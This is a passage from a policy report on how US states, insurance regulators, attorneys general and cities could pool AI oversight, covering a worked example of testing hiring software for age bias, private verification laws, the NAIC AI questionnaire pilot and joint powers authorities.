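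Access by consent is quick to arrange, and Britain's AI Security Institute relies on it. But the company can then set the terms. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and given them very little time. A vendor that expects a fine at the end of the process may refuse access altogether.

A subpoena is stronger but narrower, because State A issues it for its own case and may receive the records on condition that nobody else uses them. State B would then have to demand the same logs again, and a vendor with no office there might contest the order. Answering five separate demands is also a nuisance for the vendor, so it may agree to hand everything over once under a common confidentiality agreement. Members could make this routine by each passing the same short law that lets their regulators appoint the unit as their agent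 and share what it collects. US insurance regulators have started with a common questionnaire about companies' use of AI. Giving the unit its own subpoena power would go further, although courts limit how much power states can hand to a joint body.

Even a government's own auditors can fail to get the data they request. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its automated system. Kalkar and colleagues recount that when the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which delayed later audits. Illinois has tried to set the terms of auditors' access to frontier developers in advance. Its new law gives auditors access to all the materials they need but requires them to follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements, according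 to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). That arrangement is reasonable as long as the developer cannot use its protocols to keep auditors out.

If a company objects to a request, Kalkar and colleagues would let it propose an alternative and have an impartial arbitrator decide. They would also let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not pass by withholding it. State A's law should go further and make refusing access an offence in itself, because a finding of insufficient evidence does not prove discrimination.

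### Running the test

The unit assembles 2,000 job applications, half of them from people under 40. A panel of recruiters who cannot see the applicants' ages or scores marks each person as qualified or not. The unit then runs all the applications through the software.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, in the panel's view | 500 | 400 |
| Qualified but rejected | 100 (20%) | 120 (30%) |
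| Unqualified but passed | 50 (10%) | 60 (10%) |
| Passed in total | 450 (45%) | 340 (34%) |

The software passes older applicants at 76% of the rate for younger ones, and it rejects 30% of qualified older applicants, compared with 20% of qualified younger ones.

The vendor will attack the choices behind these figures. The recruiters may share the software's biases, the unit may have tested an old version, and real employers may use a different cut-off. The unit could also have run many comparisons in search of a gap. If it made 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Kalkar and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators record their plan before testing begins and report planned tests separately from later exploration.

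The results also depend on chance, and another 2,000 applications would give slightly different ones. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from about 68% to 84%, so if State A's law sets the limit at 80%, the test does not settle whether the software breaks it. The gap of ten percentage points between the rejection rates has an interval of about 4 to 16 points. With four times as many applications and the same rates, the intervals would narrow to 71.5–79.8% and roughly 7–13 points. The unit can choose a large enough sample only if it knows the members' legal limits before it starts.

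### The same figures under five laws

The five states forbid different things.

| State | What its law forbids | What the figures settle |
|---|---|---|
| A | Passing an age group at less than 80% of the rate for another | A breach, but only with the larger sample |
| B | A gap of more than five points between groups in the rejection of qualified people | A breach, but only with the larger sample |
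| C | Any substantial gap, unless the employer proves that the software predicts job performance and no fairer tool would do | There is a gap, and the employer must now justify it |
| D | Deliberate discrimination | Very little, since the case depends on emails and design records |
| E | Screening applicants by software without telling them | Nothing |

States A, B and C can all use the same measurements, but not one another's verdicts. The unit's report should therefore give the rates and their uncertainty and leave out the word "discrimination". If the unit used that word, it would be adopting one state's definition, and the vendor's lawyers in State D would point this out. The report should also include every measure that a member's law depends on. A report with only the total pass rates would help State A but not State B.

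Laws can also change while the measurements remain accurate. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement in May 2026. In a case like this one, the new law would shift the focus from the gap between older and younger applicants to what the employer had told them.

Results for hiring software are hard to reuse, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that no finding should transfer automatically to another jurisdiction. This finding transfers because employers in all five states run the same version with the same cut-off. If State B's employers set a higher cut-off, the rates would change, but the unit could report results for a range of cut-offs with almost no extra work. To show that the software harmed particular people, State B would still need logs from its own employers.

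### Who may read the report

The unit now has to get its report, the raw data and some of the vendor's secrets to members who are allowed to hold them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving different readers different versions. Where a company has to correct something, the regulator or court would see the full record. An employer would learn how the software performs in its own workplace without seeing the vendor's trade secrets. Policymakers and standards bodies would get anonymous results across many evaluations, and the public would get a short statement of what the evaluators tested, what they found and what they could not establish.

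The risk of leaks grows as more states join. A document that is confidential in State A may be open to any journalist who requests it under State B's public-records law, and one careless member could lead the vendor to stop cooperating with all five. Each member therefore needs a public-records exemption that covers such documents, or the unit can keep the file and let officials read it in a secure system that prevents copying. The unit should also remove applicants' names before any data crosses a state border.

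A vendor might call an embarrassing rejection rate a trade secret to keep it confidential. Kalkar and colleagues insist that companies should not be able to suppress material findings. They would let a company respond, correct the problem and ask for a retest, and would keep any unresolved dispute on the record.

### The decision and the courtroom

Each state now combines the report with its own law and facts, then closes the case, issues a warning, negotiates or seeks a penalty. A state may also do nothing, perhaps because the vendor is a large local employer, and the other members cannot force it to act.

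Separate decisions can still lead to a common remedy. If the vendor reduced the software's errors on older applicants to the level for younger ones, the software would pass 38% of older applicants. That is 84% of the rate for younger applicants, so the change would satisfy both State A and State B. The vendor would probably prefer one settlement with both states to two lawsuits.

If State A goes to court, it will need the test data, the code and a witness who can explain them under cross-examination. The company's expert will ask how anyone knows the method works. Widespread use is a weak answer, since Kalkar and colleagues argue that a method's credibility should rest on evidence of what it can measure and under what conditions. The unit could collect this evidence before any case by planting a known bias in a test program and checking that its method finds it.

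Witnesses are also scarce. If three members sue, the same engineer may have to testify three times, and anything said in one trial can be used in cross-examination in the next. The members should budget for testimony separately, or the unit will stop testing whenever a case goes to trial.

Judges will still weigh the evidence for themselves. California's new law on AI verifiers, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit done to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The same rule applies when a company holds a favourable audit.

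### Testers who cannot punish

National governments have also tended to separate testing from enforcement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 countries and territories and the EU, none of which had a frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched statutes, official gazettes, guidance and bills for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The search covered four areas: assessing large-scale risks; evaluating and verifying systems; prohibiting uses and monitoring for breaches; and reporting serious incidents.

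They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions, and recorded 205 cases in which a completed search found nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus models helped extract 471 of these 587 records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

Evaluation and verification account for 136 provisions in 16 jurisdictions, but only six, about 4%, are binding law, compared with 22% across all four areas. Two of the six set up institutions without requiring anyone to test anything. The other four are an EU duty on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, a South Korean duty that also applies to developers, an assessment that the European Commission carries out itself, and a Brazilian rule requiring audits of AI used in the courts. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require self-assessment, and 30 allow for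 an independent third party.

Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have a safety institute or an equivalent evaluation body. Ten of these bodies, in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland, have no enforcement powers. The eleventh, the EU's AI Office, can demand information, run evaluations, restrict a model and impose fines. At one point Schwab and colleagues write that no named institute has enforcement powers, which is true only if the AI Office does not count as an institute.

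The paper has other small inconsistencies. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but the text lists South Korea's. Its summary table lists an evaluation rule for Taiwan, although according to the text Taiwan has none. Correcting these would change some counts by one but not the overall pattern.

A more serious limit is that the researchers coded legal texts, which can be a poor guide to practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. A regulator that already licenses a company may therefore get it to act on a shared test report without any new AI law. The study offers good evidence about how governments set up testing institutes, but much weaker evidence about a state labour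 department, because it also omits the United States and software built only for hiring.

Keeping testers separate from penalties has advantages, because a company will show more to people who cannot fine it, and testers who gain nothing from a conviction have less reason to exaggerate. India's AI guidelines apply the same reasoning to incident reports, which carry no threat of a penalty. But separation can also mean that no one acts on a finding. Britain's institute can publish a worrying result but cannot make the developer change anything. Khan similarly criticizes OpenAI's plan, under which a federal evaluator could not block a release, and describes the result as a well-funded team of government testers attached to a disclosure rule. For the worst risks, Khan argues, disclosure will not stop a dangerous release, and liability afterwards will not undo the harm.

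Keeping a shared unit separate from enforcement makes sense as long as the unit has to send its findings, within a fixed time, to every member with power over the company. Such duties are easy to leave out, and fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the middle-power study require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority. Members also need subpoenas in reserve, because a company that sees fines follow reports will soon treat the unit as part of the prosecution, whatever its charter promises. Members could preserve some candour by letting companies submit unreleased products voluntarily, promising to use the results only to get problems fixed, and handling complaints like State A's separately.

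### Who should do the testing

The unit could employ its own testers, hire a university or rely on private firms licensed by a government. Public staff do not depend on the companies, can handle secret information and can appear in court for years after a test, but they are hard to recruit at public salaries. Testing frontier models is at least a limited task, since Khan counts roughly five developers. Khan also argues that government testers could be faster to set up and easier to keep independent than a new industry of private assessors. Outside assessors make more sense where there are too many products for officials to test, as with hiring software.

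Universities have statisticians and specialists in fields like medicine and employment, and a state can usually hire its own university by contract. But academics want to publish, doctoral students leave, and few researchers would want to spend weeks being cross-examined about recruitment software. A department that takes money or free computing from AI companies also has a conflict of interest. Universities may be most useful for designing methods and checking that they work, a role that Kalkar and colleagues give to research bodies, academic laboratories and measurement institutes.

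The best-known plan for private testing is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. It proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a high standard of care. Developers would join voluntarily and in return gain protection from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models.

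Ball aimed the plan mainly at physical harm and property loss, and left out civil rights claims. A government could add algorithmic bias, but it would then have to protect certified companies from civil rights suits too. If State A did that, it could lose the case it wants to bring against the screening software. The plan therefore suits cyberattacks and fraud much better than hiring.

Fathom now promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private expert bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped develop the model, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the government should not simply pay for its own testers, because the necessary tests do not exist yet. In her view, a licensed industry would attract the investment and talent to invent them, whereas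 today a few small groups rely on whatever access they can negotiate. This is a reasonable argument about research, but it is less convincing for bias in hiring software, which evaluators already know how to measure.

One objection is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so lenient firms would win more business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks took risky mortgage securities from one rating agency to another until they got the grade they wanted. Kalkar and colleagues reply that companies should pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose independent administrator would assign and pay the verifiers.

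This would remove the main incentive to be lenient, but two of the precedents they cite are weaker than they look. Fees on American public companies pay for a board that oversees auditors, but each company still picks its own auditor, and drug companies' fees pay for reviews by a public agency. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer match, because it can appoint an expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. A common fund also needs a law that compels companies to take part, since a developer that dislikes its verifier can leave a voluntary scheme. The fund would not change who the verifiers are, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the frontier companies' staff and contractors.

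### What states have enacted

Four states have passed laws on private verification or independent audits, and only Illinois requires any company to undergo one.

| State | Signed in 2026 | What the law does | Must any company take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | April | Orders a study of IVOs | No |
| Connecticut | June | Creates a pilot with up to five IVOs | No |
| Illinois | July | Requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Yes |
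| California | September | Has a state agency designate IVOs | No |

Fathom (2026) presented Virginia as the first state to advance the idea, but the state's law only directs a legislative commission to evaluate it. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) let the state's consumer protection department approve the verifiers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but a verifier's mistake could help the wrong side in court.

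The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits begin. Developers must hire their own auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), so the objection to developers choosing their own verifier applies directly. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the frontier companies, but the state has not named a body to license them.

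California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its application rules and criteria. Its law lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. A verifier could still favor a company in the hope of repeat business. A companion law will create a register of AI auditors by 2029. Fathom welcomed the governor's November roadmap for carrying out the new laws, saying it reflected Fathom's own recommendations. A group of small states could save money by adopting California's list of verifiers once it exists and having their shared unit assign one to each company. They would need a law like Illinois's to make companies accept the assigned verifier.

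## Sharing tools, experts and investigations without a new agency

Governments can start pooling oversight before they have a shared unit or a list of licensed verifiers. In the lightest form, each government keeps its own powers, staff and budget, and its officials agree to ask companies the same questions, lend each other expertise or divide up the work on a case. A memorandum between agency heads is usually enough, without a vote in any legislature, and a member that loses interest can simply stop taking part. Cities do something similar when they reuse contract templates from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local agencies that San José started.

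### The insurance regulators' questionnaire

State insurance departments have gone furthest in applying this approach to AI. Each state supervises its own insurers, although a body created by interstate compact approves some insurance products. Department heads meet through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has permanent staff and drafts handbooks and model rules that states may adopt. In 2023 it issued a model bulletin on how insurers should govern their use of AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes the next step, a standard set of questions for requesting evidence that insurers meet the bulletin's expectations.

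Twelve states tried out the questionnaire from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. NAIC's February plan, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), listed ten of them, and California and Louisiana had joined by March. Small states contributed to the work as well as receiving help. Mary Block, an official from Vermont, which has about 650,000 people, is a vice-chair of the working group that wrote the questionnaire, and she presented the changes to half of it.

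The questionnaire has four parts, called exhibits.

| Exhibit | What the insurer supplies | Why a regulator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of the business, such as marketing, underwriting and claims, and how many directly affect consumers or the company's finances | To decide whether to ask anything else |
| B | Its rules for governing AI, as a narrative or a checklist | To see who is responsible for the systems and how the company tests them |
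| C | Details of the systems it considers high-risk, including their limitations | To examine the controls on those systems |
| D | The kinds of data the systems use, such as age, race and medical diagnoses | To find possible sources of unfair treatment |

A regulator can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk work. In the pilot, companies often received several exhibits at once because the states wanted to test the whole document.

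The states concentrated on domestic insurers, those for which they are the home regulator. This limits duplication, since each insurer has one home state, but a group with subsidiaries in several states could still hear from several departments. Staff in the participating states could take training on AI and on the questionnaire. Officials planned to meet monthly to compare experiences and avoid sending a company the same request twice, but according to NAIC (2026) they met almost every week.

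Each department was free to add or change questions. Some states included the exhibits in examinations they had already scheduled, while others sent them as a one-off questionnaire. Under the plan, departments were asked to be as consistent as possible, but no one had the authority to require it.

The examining state's law determines whether an insurer's answers stay confidential. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, warned insurers not to assume that protection was automatic and advised them to identify the relevant statute before replying. State law also limits what regulators can share. Wisconsin can pass an insurer's answers to Vermont only if Wisconsin's law allows it and Vermont can keep them confidential. Officials can discuss what they learned about the questions much more freely than they can exchange the answers.

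### What insurers objected to

Before the pilot started, insurers' trade groups complained in a joint letter in December 2025 of a "lack of detail and guidance" about it, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup*. Ten companies were due to take part at the time, Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

The fullest objections came from the American Council of Life Insurers, whose 275 members hold 93% of the industry's assets. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle, 2025), the council asked that companies be able to decline, that no one be penalised for the pilot's findings, and that every state use the questionnaire in the same way.

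The regulators could not promise any of this for one another. When an industry representative asked whether the pilot would be mandatory, Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, replied that the association had no authority to bind the states, according to NAIC's *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025). Each state would decide whether to take part and how to deal with its companies. Foley & Lardner reported that a state could make participation compulsory, and that some regulators were assuring companies they would not use the pilot to check compliance. An insurer's protection therefore depended on which state had written to it.

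Duplicate requests were a more practical complaint. The life insurers wanted regulators to accept any answer a company had given another state within the past 12 months, unless they had a specific reason not to. The February draft said only that regulators "may accept" earlier answers that were still current. A firmer rule would have saved companies work, but each state would have had to trust the others' questions, which was difficult while every state could rewrite them.

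Regulators made some of the changes insurers wanted. They removed questions about AI's indirect effects on consumers and dropped a request for consumer complaint figures from Exhibit A, although they still thought the figures important. They kept Exhibit D, which the council had called too burdensome, and continued to use one questionnaire for both consumer-protection and financial examinations. The council had argued that these examinations had different purposes and legal bases, and that the questions suited consumer-protection examinations much better.

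Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the association, had a different worry. A proposed model law on AI was missing from the agenda for the December meeting, and he feared a delay to new rights, such as the right to see and correct the data that insurers use. Industry representatives said they all agreed that no such law was needed. Humphreys replied that no decision had been made and that the pilot could help identify gaps in existing rules. Regulators can agree on a questionnaire more easily than on a law, partly because a questionnaire gives consumers no new rights, so if they start with the questionnaire they may take years to return to the law.

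### A new name and a wider scope

By August 2026 the working group had renamed the questionnaire the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS, the old name, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, had caused confusion about its purpose. The questionnaire asks insurers to describe their AI systems, and an examiner would still have to check the answers. It does not certify or rate the systems, though the word "evaluation" might suggest that regulators were testing them.

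The next draft, version 5.0, came out for public comment in September and explicitly covered machine learning. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described it as a broadening of the pilot. The association staff's summary of the draft, NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, describes the change more modestly, as new guidance on what machine learning is, with generalized linear models as the example. These models are statistical formulas that estimate, for instance, how a driver's age affects the chance of an accident.

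The staff description is probably more accurate. The February draft already defined an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, which covers pricing formulas. But the change settled an argument with the life insurers, who had asked regulators to leave out algorithms that do not make decisions by themselves. The new draft states that generalized linear models can also cause unfair discrimination. Exhibit A now counts them in separate columns from generative AI and other machine learning, so a regulator interested only in chatbots can ignore them. The pilot was nearly over by then, so most participating insurers had probably answered an earlier version without these columns.

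The draft also calls for an inventory of the insurer's models and each model's "inherent risk", meaning the risk before any safeguards. The insurer makes that judgement itself, so a system it underrates can stay out of Exhibit C unless the regulator knows enough to question the rating.

The association planned two more drafts and aimed to adopt the final one at its fall meeting in November 2026. The result had not been widely reported by early December, so the supplement is best treated as a late draft. A vote would matter less than it would for a regulation because the exhibits are optional, so a state can use the draft without waiting or ignore the final version. In mid-November the insurance department of California, one of the pilot states, separately asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on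 AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

### What a questionnaire can find

The pilot helps insurance departments that have no AI specialist. It gives their examiners a list of questions that colleagues have tried on real companies, and people in eleven other states to ask when an answer makes no sense. Training helps too, but the list probably matters more, because examiners without technical knowledge find it hard to know what to ask.

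Edin Imsirovic, of the insurance rating agency AM Best, told the working group what kind of answers to expect. Insurers most often said, usually in conversation, that a human was "in the loop", and Imsirovic had seen little written evidence of how companies governed AI. Imsirovic advised asking for an example of a person who had challenged, changed or stopped an AI system's decision. An examiner can ask for that without an engineering degree, and a company that can't find an example may have human reviewers who rarely intervene.

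Comparing answers could also reveal risks that no single insurer can see. Imsirovic pointed out that many insurers may depend on the same vendor or model, while each knows only about its own contract. If twelve states compared the vendors named in their exhibits, they could find any shared supplier and examine it once. They would need confidentiality rules that let them compare names, and some way to reach the supplier, which usually has no insurance licence. A separate group at the association has drafted a framework for overseeing outside suppliers of pricing and underwriting models, and commenters complained about duplication and uneven confidentiality, according to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

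A questionnaire cannot establish whether a system treats people fairly. Two insurers can submit the same good policy and apply it very differently, and a regulator would have to test the system or study its decisions to find out. So far the pilot's visible product is a better questionnaire, which more clearly defines terms that had confused people, including "AI system" and "direct consumer impact". That is useful, but it does not show that the states found harmful systems or made any insurer change one.

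The model also depends on a power that most AI regulators lack. Insurers answer the department's questions because it licenses them and can examine their records. A banking or utility regulator could easily copy the exhibits, but a state that sent them to a chatbot developer would have no licence to rely on, and the developer might refuse or not reply.

### One form for incident reports

The insurance departments are also trying to share a system for receiving reports. Twenty-eight jurisdictions have adopted differing versions of a rule that requires insurers to notify regulators of a cybersecurity incident. The association's proposed portal would replace the separate filings with one form that covers all the variations. Michael Peterson, a Virginia official, argued that the portal could attract new members, because a state that adopted the rule along with the portal would reduce companies'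 paperwork instead of adding to it.

Frontier AI developers face a smaller version of the same problem, since California and New York set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. A joint form would be cheap to build and would let both states see each report, but storing the reports together would also make them a better target for thieves. After the association suffered a cyber incident in the summer of 2026, regulators asked for a security review of the portal before the association's executive committee considered the project. A store of reports on flaws in frontier models would need at least as careful a review.

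### Privacy regulators

The Consortium of Privacy Regulators began in April 2025 with eight members: the California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined in October. Under its memorandum of understanding, members meet regularly, share expertise and resources, and coordinate investigations of possible violations of their laws. They give the group none of their own powers, and a member can decline any case.

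The laws are similar enough to make this practical. All ten regulators enforce rights to see and delete personal data and to stop companies from selling it. Most of their states also let residents opt out of profiling that leads to significant decisions, such as those on credit or housing, and Minnesota lets people question the result. These rights apply to many commercial AI products, so the consortium may be better suited to joint work on AI than its name suggests.

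Its first public joint action came in September 2025, when the California agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a sweep of businesses that appeared to ignore the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that tells sites not to sell or share the user's data. The four offices wrote to companies asking them to comply.

The target was well chosen because the check is simple and almost identical in each state. An investigator turns on the signal, visits a website and records whether it keeps sending data to advertisers. Once one office has a working method, the others can repeat it with little extra work. Testing whether a tenant-screening product profiles people unfairly would be much harder, since investigators would need the company's data and would have to argue about statistics. The sweep shows that privacy regulators can coordinate a standard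 technical check, but it is little evidence of whether they could share a difficult evaluation. Only four of the members took part, two of them from California.

### Attorneys general

Attorneys general have run joint cases for decades. Typically one or two offices take an interest in a company and invite the others to join. The participants sign an agreement to keep shared evidence confidential, and a few offices form an executive committee that demands documents, interviews witnesses, hires experts and negotiates. The group has no legal powers, so every demand rests on a particular state's law. Companies often prefer to hand over documents once for the whole group, and they may agree to suspend the deadline for lawsuits during the talks.

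If the talks succeed, the company signs nearly the same settlement with each state, and each attorney general files it in a local court. The states divide the money by a formula that usually gives the lead offices more, to cover their extra work. Other states can join quite late by reviewing the terms and signing.

Google's settlement over location tracking shows how unevenly states can share the work of a joint investigation. In November 2022 the company agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million over claims that it had continued to record people's movements after they switched off a location setting. Oregon and Nebraska led the negotiations, and eight other states assisted. The remaining 30 got the same promises from Google with much less effort. The states began investigating after a 2018 Associated Press story, whose results computer scientists at Princeton had confirmed, so the initial technical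 finding came from outside government.

This works well for a state without specialists, because a few days of a lawyer's time can win its residents the same remedy as everyone else's. But the state can't choose the company, the question or the timing. If a tenant-screening firm operates only in that state and one neighbour, other offices have little reason to spend money on investigating it.

Large states can also do better by themselves. Texas stayed out of the 40-state settlement, sued Google alone and won $1.375 billion in May 2025, about three and a half times what the 40 states received together. The amounts are not directly comparable because the Texas deal settled more claims, including some about face and voice data, but an attorney general with enough staff to litigate alone may still question what a joint case would add. Even states that agree on a target may sue separately. When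 attorneys general sued Meta over its effect on children in October 2023, 33 states filed one federal complaint, and nine other offices sued in their own courts.

### The AI task force and OpenAI

Attorneys general have begun to organise around AI in the same way. In November 2025 Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced an AI task force with the Attorney General Alliance, through which attorneys general cooperate. OpenAI and Microsoft took part from the start. The task force is meant to identify new risks, develop basic safeguards for AI developers and give the offices a regular place to discuss the technology. It has no power to impose those safeguards, but an attorney general could later argue that a company fell short of what its competitors had accepted as reasonable.

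The companies' presence lets an office with no AI staff learn how a chatbot works from the people who built it, but it also lets those people influence which safeguards seem reasonable. This conflict soon became real, with 42 states reportedly taking part in an investigation of OpenAI in June 2026. Officials who rely on a company for explanations need another source once they investigate it, such as a university or an expert they pay themselves.

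The number of states involved measures political support and bargaining power, but it is only a weak guide to technical strength. If the work divides as it did in the Google case, about ten offices would do most of it, and few of them would have machine-learning staff. New York's new AI unit is an obvious candidate to take on such work, although it would have to fit it around its own cases.

### What cooperation cannot pay for

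The earlier example of five governments suggests why cooperation by agreement has limited benefits. Almost all of their saving came from paying for one technical team instead of five. Governments that share only questions and reports do not get that saving because they have not hired a common team.

The five states can get some of the benefit of pooling if one of them already has a team. Suppose the largest spends $3.4 million on its own evaluators and shares the results. The other four receive reports on the three products that everyone wanted to test, and spend little beyond the staff time needed to read them. But they still have nobody to do their local evaluations. Most of the funding for their AI oversight also depends on another state's legislature, which has no duty to their residents and could cut the team when its budget is tight.

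Insurance regulators are better placed than the others because their association has staff who can draft documents and organise training. Attorneys general also have a national association, which holds money from past settlements that can help states pay for experts, chiefly in antitrust cases. The privacy consortium has no comparable budget. In all of these groups, a shared expert is usually an employee whom one state lends or a consultant whose bill the participants split for a single case. This works for a lawsuit but is a poor way to keep up with frontier models, because the states lose the consultant's knowledge when the consultant leaves.

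Voluntary participation also weakens the groups. Nobody can require a state to join, and each absence means fewer answers to compare and fewer experienced examiners on the calls. Officials from 39 states attended the insurance working group's August meeting, but only 12 states were running the pilot. New York, despite its large financial regulator, was not one of them.

A small state can improve its position without creating an agency. It can pass a law that lets its regulators exchange confidential records with other states, so that it is ready when an investigation begins. It can also help pay for the lead state's expert. Contributing $100,000 would cost less than hiring one engineer, and it would probably give the smaller state more say over what the expert tests than signing the final settlement would.

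## Joint powers authorities for cities and counties

Sometimes one shared expert is enough for a city. *The Local Lawmaking Loophole*, a 2024 Yale Law Journal article by Rosenbaum, mentions a contract under which San Diego and its regional airport authority shared one employee who knew both airport management and land-use planning. But a team of engineers needs a permanent employer, and few cities would want to employ a team on behalf of thirty others. California's local governments often solve this problem with a joint powers authority, a separate public body they create by agreement to use a power each already has.

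### Setting one up

Under California's Joint Exercise of Powers Act, each member's governing body, usually a city council or county board of supervisors, first approves an agreement stating which power the members will use together. Members can also include school districts, water districts, state and federal agencies, and public bodies in other states. If the agreement creates a separate body, that body must file a notice with the Secretary of State.

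The agreement also sets who sits on the board and how votes count. Many authorities give each member one seat, which goes to an elected official or a senior manager. An authority can hire staff, sign contracts, own equipment, borrow money and go to court in its own name, so an AI authority could own the test computers and negotiate with a vendor once for all its members. The agreement must name one member whose legal restrictions the authority will follow, so choosing a city with slow purchasing rules will slow the authority's purchases.

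Members are responsible for the authority's debts unless the agreement says otherwise, as it usually does. The agreement cannot exempt them from pension debts if the authority joins a public retirement system. Members are also jointly liable for injuries caused by negligent work under the agreement, so an injured person can collect the full sum from any one of them. If an AI authority carelessly approved a tool that then cut off people's housing aid, every member could face the claims. The agreement should therefore specify who reimburses whom, and the authority should carry insurance.

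The Act largely lets each agreement set its own withdrawal terms. A typical clause requires several months' notice and makes the departing member pay its share of existing obligations. A state legislature can also change the terms later. In 1986 a group of Kansas school districts signed a special-education agreement that any of them could leave and that would expire in 1989. Rosenbaum recounts that Kansas legislators made such agreements perpetual in 1987, because a departing district could leave the others with extra costs. The state's supreme court upheld the change. A similar law would protect an AI team from losing its main funder, but cities might be slower to join if they feared they could never leave.

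### The common-power rule

California's Government Code section 6502 lets public agencies jointly exercise "any power common to the contracting parties", including a power to levy fees or taxes, so every member must already hold the power. The California Supreme Court held in 1940 that the law creates no new powers, only a new procedure for using existing ones. The power to issue bonds is a limited exception.

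A dispute over one authority, Cooperative Personnel Services (now CPS HR Consulting), shows how the rule works. It writes and runs recruitment exams, trains staff and advises managers, services that small governments can rarely afford alone, and it supports itself by charging fees. In 2000 it had seven members: the State Personnel Board, Sacramento and Sonoma counties, San Francisco, Anaheim, a school district in Hayward and a water utility in the East Bay. A state senator asked whether it could also run exams for state professional licences, such as those for chiropractors and acupuncturists.

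In *Opinion No. 99-803*, Lockyer and Summers (2000) concluded for the state attorney general's office that the joint powers authority could test public employees but not licence applicants. Every member hires people, and examining them is incidental to hiring. No member issues state professional licences, so the members had no power to test applicants that they could share. Lockyer and Summers accepted that writing, running and scoring the exams was the same work in both cases, but the members had the legal power to do it only for employees.

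California's attorney general also concluded that the authority could sell recruitment services to governments that had not joined, because each would have its own power to hire. An attorney general's opinion does not bind the state's courts, but they usually give it considerable weight.

### What cities could share

The opinion's reasoning applies well to AI, although the opinion never mentions it. Every city buys software, and testing a product before buying it is incidental to purchasing, just as an exam is incidental to hiring.

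| Function | Power behind it | Could California cities share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an AI tool before purchase | Buying goods and services | Yes |
| Monitoring AI that city departments use | Running those departments | Yes |
| Reviewing vendors and drafting contract terms | Making contracts | Yes |
| Policing how local employers or landlords use AI | Making local rules for health, safety and welfare | Doubtful, because state law restricts much of this |
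| Regulating frontier developers' handling of catastrophic risk | None | No |

Cities already have work that a shared team could do. *Local Leaders Navigate AI Governance, Infrastructure and Community Conversations* (Jordan, 2026) describes a trial in Avondale, Arizona, of AI that drafts police reports from body-camera footage. Officers review and approve each report. If ten police departments were considering the same product, an authority could test it on recordings it had already checked and count the details that the drafts invented or left out. Each department would then only need to watch for problems with its own cameras and officers. Louisville, Kentucky, is trying to find "shadow AI", the tools that employees use without formal review, and other cities could reuse its search methods.

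Fees would have to be low enough for small towns. Suppose 30 cities create an authority with three reviewers and split its $750,000 annual budget, paying $25,000 each. If the authority could also sell 75 reviews a year to non-members at $4,000 each without hiring anyone, each member's share would drop to $15,000. A town that struggled to find $1,495 for cyber defence would not join at that price, but it might pay for one review before signing a large software contract.

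### Power over private companies

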